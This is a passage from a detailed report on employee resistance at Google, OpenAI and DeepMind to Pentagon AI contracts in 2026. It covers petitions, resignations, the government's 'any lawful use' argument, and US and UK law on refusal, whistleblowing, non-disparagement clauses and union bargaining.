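Turner's campaign had begun with Google's sales to immigration agencies. In February he asked Jeff Dean for help, and Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. After the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, Turner turned to the military contract and organised the petition asking Dean to stop any deal without red lines. Many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of people in any country, but to improve their chances they asked only for protection of Americans. Turner later regretted making this concession before negotiations had begun.

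Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and proposed that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who referred Turner's draft contract terms to two senior policy staff. They never told Turner what they thought of them. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. Turner circulated a memo predicting that it would, citing the company's many government contracts and the antitrust cases against it, but he did not persuade them. The managers may have believed what they told him, but such reassurances give worried employees a reason to wait until the company has signed.

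His attempt to get help from outside Google also failed. Mark Nitzberg, interim director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, had told him that Stuart Russell would sign a statement on the association's behalf if two-thirds of members voted in favour, and would otherwise sign one personally. Neither statement appeared, and one reason Nitzberg gave was that Anthropic had already made its own statement. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, also declined to comment publicly.

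In September 2025, Russell, Nitzberg and Bengio had signed an international call to ban mass surveillance by AI and lethal autonomous weapons. Turner is the only source for much of this account, and he avoids quoting private conversations, so their case may be stronger than it looks. Still, the association could have published a one-paragraph statement without the Pentagon's permission, and it had two months to do so before Google signed its contract.

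Turner was one of more than 600 employees who signed the April letter to Pichai. He thought a total refusal of classified work was the wrong demand, but he signed because he preferred it to having no limit. Google did not announce its contract internally, and he learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 p.m. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to the DeepMind researcher whom Nolan interviewed. Management responded in a memo, saying that Google "proudly" worked with the military but not explicitly acknowledging the new agreement. The researcher thought many colleagues had not heard of the letter either.

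A few people resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its contract, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". At Google, Turner left after the April deal and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. René Mayrhofer, a security director for the Android phone system, also left, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori stopped work the day after news of the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human". None of these resignations is known to have changed a contract.

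### Signs that the pressure had an effect

OpenAI's revision is the best candidate for a case where staff pressure worked. The company changed its contract within three days, and some of its staff had publicly opposed the original. But customers were also leaving, and the press was attacking the contract's wording clause by clause. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI had good reason to amend the contract even if no employees had objected. Staff probably contributed, but there is no way to say how much.

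The New York Times reported on 18 March that the legal brief had made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google, a reluctance that dated from the Project Maven protest. Turner takes some credit, since he had introduced Dean and almost half of Google's other signers to the brief. But Google had its contract less than six weeks later, so any delay was short. The reluctance may also have backfired, because a supplier that has to prove its reliability has little room to insist on limits. This might help explain why Google's terms were so permissive, though nobody involved has confirmed it.

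On 11 February, Google also withdrew from a Pentagon contest with a $100 million prize to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although it had been among the successful applicants. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal came two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic became public, so neither the petition to Dean nor the letters can have caused it. It may be a lasting result of the 2018 protests, which led Google to adopt AI principles and review projects against them.

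In the contest, reviewers could see that a drone-swarm project was about weapons because the Pentagon had described it that way, but a contract for "any lawful government purpose" names no specific use for them to examine. As Turner points out, the government will not tell Google when it has used Gemini to help bomb someone, so reviewers would have to weigh harms without knowing about them.

### The government's case

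Officials who defend the "any lawful use" clause argue that the decision belongs to the president and Congress, whom American voters elect, because voters cannot remove a software company's board or its engineers. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who wrote after the April ruling that "Military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief" and the Department of War. Many of the employees who objected work in London, and Liguori is Italian. An American might reasonably ask why they should have any say in what the American armed forces do within American law.

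Albergotti also argues that the people who will answer for the result of a military operation should decide how to use AI in it. If the operation goes wrong, he says, the public will blame the commanders and officials in charge, and AI companies are unlikely to share the blame. He doubts that contract limits could prevent misuse of software as general as a chatbot.

The government also needs to know that its tools will work. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that forces run a risk if a supplier can withhold or alter technology they depend on, even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage them. An officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait while a company decides whether a request breaks its rules. This worry grows as models improve, because Hegseth wants the newest ones on military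 networks within 30 days of public release, and each update gives the supplier a chance to change how the model behaves. He also thinks the United States is in a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that models may not do what people intend.

Amodei accepts much of this. He has said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he replies that a company is not commanding anyone when it declines to sell a product for some purpose. The Pentagon can go elsewhere, and he described choosing contractors as its prerogative. Lin makes the same point in remarking that the Pentagon could stop using Claude.

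The argument that the Pentagon can switch suppliers is strongest before a sale. Once Claude was running on classified networks, the Pentagon needed more than six months to remove it, so it could not switch immediately. Anthropic's offer to keep supplying Claude during the change solved much of this problem, though officials would have had to trust a company they were openly in conflict with.

Another reply is that government lawyers usually decide whether a secret operation is "lawful", and nobody else may see their reasoning. Turner gives the example of American strikes on boats off Venezuela, which the Pentagon called legal and some independent experts considered possible war crimes. The law can also lag behind technology, as it has with purchased data. Amodei noted that those purchases were legal even though members of both parties in Congress opposed them. A supplier's limit could fill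 the gap until Congress acts, and Turner's draft terms would have allowed Google to drop its limits once Congress had passed substantial legislation. But Congress may have left the law alone because most members are content with it, in which case the supplier would be overriding elected legislators.

The disagreement over autonomous weapons is narrower than it looks. Both sides want reliable systems, and Amodei's objection was that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Joint tests could have produced evidence of its reliability without requiring the Pentagon to give up any authority.

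The argument from democratic authority is much stronger against use restrictions than against disclosure. Employees who stop a lawful use take a decision away from elected officials. Persuading the government to tell Congress how it uses AI leaves such decisions with those officials and helps legislators exercise the authority that the government invokes. Yet the letters and petitions of 2026 mostly asked for bans on particular uses or on classified work altogether. Turner's draft terms were a partial exception, because they would have let Google see the government's legal reasoning, but they did not provide for any disclosure to legislators or the public.

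### Buying from many suppliers

The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Anthropic by buying from more companies. Hegseth had begun preparing for this before the dispute became public. His January memo required project managers to build AI systems from interchangeable parts, so that another company could replace a component without help from the original supplier. He also ordered every part of the department to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists and to submit hiring plans within 60 days.

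Of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, Nvidia mainly makes chips and Oracle mainly sells databases and computing services, so fewer than eight can supply a leading general-purpose model. Losing both Google and OpenAI would still be a setback. But when the Pentagon lost Anthropic, whose model it had been using for classified work, it replaced it in about seven months during a war. If project managers follow the memo, the next change should take less time.

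The Pentagon's use of several suppliers also reduces employees' leverage inside each company, because it now loses little if one supplier refuses. The February joint letter covered only two of the companies that now supply classified networks, and about eight in nine of its signers worked for Google.

According to Vincent, the Pentagon has begun to deploy leading models that companies have tuned specifically for military use, which might help objectors a little. The people who do this tuning know who the customer is, unlike a researcher who improves Gemini for everyone, so a right to decline military projects would protect them more effectively than it protects most AI researchers now. The companies would also find it easier to staff the work with volunteers.

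## Law: what researchers may refuse, disclose and bargain over

Researchers who objected to their employers' military contracts in 2026 were free to resign, and a few did. The law helps them much less if they want to keep their jobs while refusing particular work, telling outsiders what they know, or making the company negotiate with them over which customers it serves.

### Resigning and refusing

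No American or British court will order someone to keep working for an employer. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude, and a 1992 British statute stops courts from compelling an employee to work. Contracts can still discourage people from leaving. Google DeepMind has barred some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). English courts enforce such terms if they go no further than the employer reasonably needs, while California treats nearly all of them as void. Non-compete terms also weaken the threat to resign, because much of an employer's fear of losing a top researcher is that a rival will hire them at once.

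Refusing a task is riskier than resigning. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer may dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who had objected to testing a drug that contained saccharin. The judges accepted that professionals might sue if dismissed for refusing to break a clear rule in their profession's code, but they would not protect someone who acted only on personal morals. They found the Hippocratic oath too general to help her. The Association for Computing Machinery's instruction to avoid harm is probably too general as well.

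Religious objectors have a stronger claim. American employers must accommodate a religious belief unless doing so would be a substantial burden on the business, and federal regulators count some deeply held moral beliefs as religious. In the best-known case about weapons work, Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, resigned after his employer moved him from making sheet steel to making tank turrets. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that Indiana had to pay him unemployment benefits, but it did not require the company to find him other work.

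British law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, provided they are serious, coherent and more than an opinion. A former Google AI engineer is testing this protection in a tribunal claim. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices and urged colleagues to join a union, and he claims that Google then discriminated against him for his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. Google disputes his account and concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. Even if he wins, the ruling would address how Google may treat employees who protest and would not give them a right to refuse work.

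### Compelling or excluding a company

A government may be able to force a company to sell to it even if it cannot force the company's researchers to work. The Korean War-era Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. But the Act exempts contracts of employment, so an order could bind Anthropic but not its engineers. If enough of them left, the company would still be legally required to deliver but would have too few people to do the work.

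It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms and that it had never sold Claude without them. The government could have replied that the limits were negotiable, because Anthropic already wrote special terms for national security customers. The Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and no judge has had to choose between these arguments.

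Staff who object to a project would be worse off if the government compelled their company to do it than if the work went to another company. After Palantir took over Project Maven, Google's engineers at least no longer had to work on it. Under a priority order, a company that refused the work would have to do it anyway.

Excluding a company is simpler than compelling it, because the government only has to stop buying. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* called the use of the supply-chain-risk label against an American company unprecedented, and quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, calling it "attempted corporate murder". The two procurement laws behind the label differ in whose sabotage they cover, which may have mattered in court. One covers sabotage by "an adversary", a term that poorly fits a San Francisco company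 that had offered to keep supplying the Pentagon during the changeover. The other covers sabotage by "any person", so it is easier to apply to a domestic supplier.

The state can exclude individuals more quietly by refusing or withdrawing a security clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since been very reluctant to review clearance decisions. An AI company with secret contracts therefore can't guarantee that a cleared employee who objects will stay on the programme.

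### What cleared staff sign

People who receive an American security clearance sign Standard Form 312, a lifelong non-disclosure agreement with the government. It forbids them to give classified information to anyone not authorised to have it. If they break it, they can lose their clearance, their job and any money they earn from the disclosure, and they can be prosecuted. Those who work with the most sensitive intelligence sign a further form, which requires them to submit anything they write on the subject for review before they show it to others.

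The government can enforce the duty to submit writing for review even when the writing reveals no secrets. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made him hand over his earnings from it.

A researcher who has never held a clearance is in a much stronger position. Mark and Scher conclude that if the United States tried to classify AI research done outside government, courts would treat the rule as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher cite the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who challenged export rules that stopped him from freely publishing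 an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court ruled in 1996 that software could be protected speech, though the case left no binding precedent. They also expect university research to get more protection than company research.

Disclosure is difficult because researchers who are legally free to speak mostly do not know what the military does with their models, and those who find out have usually signed away the right to talk about it.

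Companies have secrecy duties too. A firm with a classified contract must get government review before releasing even unclassified information about the contract to the public. The rule covers public release, so it does not obviously stop managers from telling their own staff that a contract exists. This rule alone would not explain why Google never announced its April deal internally.

### Reporting wrongdoing in secret programmes

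Cleared staff may report wrongdoing through protected channels. Defence contractors may not punish employees for reporting lawbreaking, gross waste or a serious danger to public safety to Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general or certain other officials. This protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or work for the intelligence agencies, whose staff and contractors use a separate procedure created in 1998. Under that procedure, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress.

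In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president to be credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence still withheld it from Congress for weeks, and the intelligence committees received it only after the dispute had become public.

These channels are poorly suited to the objections AI researchers have raised. The 1998 law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer might discover that the Pentagon is using Gemini to analyse purchased data about Americans. Many colleagues would oppose this, but if government lawyers consider it lawful, there may be no wrongdoing to report. If the contract banned the practice, the engineer could report a breach to the Pentagon's contract staff or to company managers, but an "any lawful use" clause removes that option.

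British law has a similar gap. It protects workers who reveal crimes, breaches of legal duty or dangers to health, and it voids any contract term that would stop them. But it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers government contractors, has no public-interest defence.

### AI whistleblower laws

Since 2024 legislators have proposed or passed protections for AI workers, mostly to address accidents and catastrophic misuse. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who deal with safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. They may report a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. An engineer could therefore use the law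 to report that a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, but probably not to report how the Pentagon uses the same model on a lawful mission.

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It extends the EU's whistleblower protections to reports that a company has broken the Act. Because Gemini is also a civilian product, Google must still meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models, and staff in the EU could report a failure to do so. They could not use the Act to challenge an army's use of Gemini. Most of DeepMind's protesters work in London, outside the EU.

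The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would come closest to covering military work. It would protect people who report a substantial danger that AI poses to public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken, and employers could not use contracts to remove that protection. As introduced, however, it protects only lawful reports, so people would still have to report classified information through existing channels.

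| Law or bill | What staff can report | Reach into military AI |
|---|---|---|
| US protection for defence contractors' staff | Lawbreaking, gross waste, serious danger | Direct, but not for intelligence agencies |
| US intelligence whistleblower law, 1998 | Serious abuse or lawbreaking | Direct, but only to inspectors general and Congress |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, breaches of the law itself | Leaves out lawful federal activity |
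| EU AI Act | Breaches of the Act | Leaves out purely military systems |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Dangers to the public or national security, breaches of AI-related law | No right to reveal secrets |
| UK whistleblowing law | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers | None if the disclosure is a crime |

### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

Most AI researchers are not covered by government secrecy rules, but they are bound by their employment contracts. When Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, she published its employment contract for researchers, which bars staff from sharing negative opinions of the company for the rest of their lives. She told Steinhorn that no other leading AI laboratory has such a restrictive term. She had been ready for Google to dismiss her over her activism, but told Breese that the risk of being sued by one of the world's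 most valuable companies was "different".

The nearest precedent is OpenAI, where departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. After the terms became public in 2024, OpenAI dropped them, and 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks.

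Google also retreated quickly. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff on 5 November. The company replied that it did not apply the clause to former employees and had already changed new recruits' contracts, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026). That week an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Researchers still wanted the company to change the older contracts, and by 1 December it was looking at ways to do so.

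A promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than removing it, because a later executive could decide to enforce it and a former employee might stay silent rather than take that risk. Index on Censorship (2026) reports that the UK's Employment Rights Act, which became law in December 2025, voids terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. That rule does not cover objections to military contracts.

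Google changed the clause within weeks of one resignation, though it had conceded nothing in response to more than 600 signatures in April. The clause was embarrassing, and Google could change it at almost no cost and without asking any customer. Google also disclosed nothing about military work by changing it. Former staff can now give their opinion of the Pentagon contract more safely, but they must still protect the company's confidential information.

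### The union drive in London

DeepMind's London staff are also trying to gain leverage by unionising. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by Wired, dates the campaign from February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. In early May 2026, days after the Pentagon deal, staff wrote to management asking it to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Their main demands were the return of that pledge, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

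The CWU reported that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind backed the request. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, pointed out that the wider staff had not voted, so the figure measures support only among members. The letter gave Google ten working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated talks.

Meetings followed but produced no agreement. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as a box-ticking exercise. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can require an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind the company.

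As of 1 December, the vote had not taken place and no date was public. Steinhorn says the unions would represent 1,200 staff, while the Wired report gives a figure of about 1,000. The unions would need only a simple majority of those voting, so if half of the 1,200 took part, 301 votes would win. The older British rule also required support from 40 per cent of everyone in the group, which would have meant at least 480 votes.

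The committee may first have to settle who belongs to the group. Wikimedia Foundation staff in Britain reached this stage in October, after the two sides failed to agree on whether to include managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The question could matter more at DeepMind, because leading researchers often manage teams. If the committee left managers out, the union would lose some of the people Google would find hardest to replace.

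Other unions with less contentious aims have had an easier time at Google. On 2 November the company agreed to let Prospect recruit in its British offices, three days after unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces, backed by fines of up to £500,000. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

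### What a recognised union could bargain over

When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. The same statute lets the two sides agree to add any other subject, and its general definition of collective bargaining includes how employers divide work and duties among employees. Management's claim that a union could negotiate only over hours and holiday pay is therefore nearly right about what the law can force, but wrong if it means that other subjects cannot be negotiated.

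One of the three demands, a right to refuse projects, concerns a worker's own duties, so it is an ordinary subject for a voluntary agreement. It can also become part of each employee's contract, which the employee can enforce in court. The other two, an ethics body and a ban on weapons work, concern how Google runs its business. British collective agreements are not legally binding unless they state that they are, so Google could probably abandon either promise much as it abandoned the 2018 pledge.

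The law on strikes draws a similar line. A union that calls a strike is protected from being sued only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 broadcasting staff planned to stop the BBC transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked them because they were objecting to the broadcast, not to their working conditions. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the answer might have been different if they had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts.

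On this reasoning, DeepMind staff could more safely strike for a right to refuse military projects than for an end to Google's contract with the Pentagon. The "research strikes" they have discussed would need a formal ballot too, because British law treats deliberately holding back work as industrial action. Staff could also strike over pay and offer to settle in return for a right to refuse, though a court that thought pay was a pretext could block the strike.

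Union recognition would bring a small legal right to information. British employers must give a recognised union the information it needs to bargain properly, but they may withhold anything they received in confidence or whose disclosure would harm national security. The right would therefore help a union obtain salary data but would hardly help it learn about a Pentagon contract.

The organisers hope that staff at other laboratories' British offices will follow them. The American rules are not much more generous. Employers there must bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but in 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company did not have to bargain over ending a contract with a customer. A decision to take on a customer would probably be treated the same way.

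### Turner's design for checkable disclosure

Turner's draft contract terms, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, tried to give staff information they could check without giving them military secrets. The draft requires people to keep control over each decision to use force, and it bans using the company's AI for bulk profiling of people who are not already under investigation. Its disclosure rules apply at several points.

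Before signing a contract that might breach either standard, the company would send it to the advisory review body. At least four of the body's seven members would be AI researchers. The body would have ten working days to report, and could take ten more. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive could override its finding, and they would have to explain why in writing.

Under an "all lawful use" contract, the company's top lawyer and two or three security-cleared members of the body would read the government's legal memoranda, and the neutral auditor would check that the customer kept to the standards.

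The yearly report would give AI staff only totals. For example, using invented figures, if the body reviewed 40 contracts, found three in breach and saw the chief executive override two of those findings, employees would learn the numbers but not which contracts were involved. Someone assigned to a particular deployment could ask about its status, and if leaders had overridden a finding against it, the company could not make that person continue. This is close to the right to refuse that the London staff want, and it would include access to the information needed to use it. The right would not help researchers who improve the general model.

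Under Turner's draft, cleared members would write unclassified summaries of secret reviews for their uncleared colleagues, who would hold a majority. The draft treats these summaries as the company's own documents, which the government could not classify. That is doubtful, because American classification rules cover information under the government's control, and anyone who paraphrases a secret has to protect the paraphrase too. Even a finding that a system lacks adequate human control could reveal that the system chooses targets.

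The draft partly addresses this. A member could stay silent if an outside lawyer confirmed that they faced real legal risk, so the government could still block a summary by making a credible legal threat. But the yearly report would have to state how many reviews secrecy had restricted. Employees would then know how often information had been withheld, which is more than Google has told them about its April deal.

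Secrecy would be a greater obstacle to the review body and the release of legal memoranda. The government could refuse clearances to known critics on the body, and even elected officials have trouble obtaining the memoranda. The Justice Department's reasoning for killing an American citizen in Yemen in 2011 became public only in 2014, after the New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union had sued. A memorandum also covers only the uses that lawyers have considered in advance, and a soldier can ask a chatbot for help with almost anything.

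Nobody at the company could see those requests on a network cut off from the internet. Turner proposed keeping general-purpose models off such networks and supplying only narrow tools for jobs such as translation or maintenance. These tools would have other abilities removed as far as possible, and their licences would expire after a year. Work involving targeting or profiling would have to run where the company could monitor it and suspend service within 72 hours.

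This would have denied the Pentagon much of what it wanted from Google. The demand is not impossible, though. OpenAI has its own cloud-only arrangement, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop", so the Pentagon evidently accepts some monitoring by a supplier. What OpenAI's cleared staff may tell their uncleared colleagues is not public.

Turner made other concessions to get the draft past Google's lawyers. A company lawyer would sit in on the body's discussions so that they counted as confidential legal advice, which would keep the findings out of reach of courts. The yearly report would go only to staff, and leaders could abolish the arrangement with 30 days' notice, so the design depends on employees being able to respond to bad news. A union could give them that ability, and could try to write the right to stop work into individual contracts, where Google could not remove it with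 a month's notice.

### What a records request revealed

The most detailed public information about the Pentagon's AI contracts came from a lawsuit The Intercept brought under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. In March 2026 OpenAI released only short extracts of its classified agreement, and The Intercept observed that the public had to trust the company's account of the rest. Six months later, the lawsuit gave the public its first look at the underlying documents.

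The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found the request for "minimal refusal rates" in an updated contract, labelled version P00003, that expanded OpenAI's 2025 deal worth up to $200 million over two years. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003. The released text, which OpenAI and the Pentagon maintain was only a draft, has the same version number as the signed contract.

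The reporters needed a legal right, lawyers and patience, but no leverage over OpenAI or the Pentagon. They got contract language, which Turner's yearly report would not have given to anyone. But the documents arrived fourteen months after the first agreements, with many passages blacked out, and they show what the Pentagon asked for, not what its staff have done with the models. Turner's plan could have led to an objection before the company signed.

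The two approaches could also work together. When an agency releases a contract, it may withhold classified passages and the company's confidential business information, and it normally lets the company object before the release. Staff could ask their employer not to object. The company could agree without the Pentagon's consent, and outsiders could partly check that it kept its word, because agencies generally have to mark each deletion with the legal reason for it.
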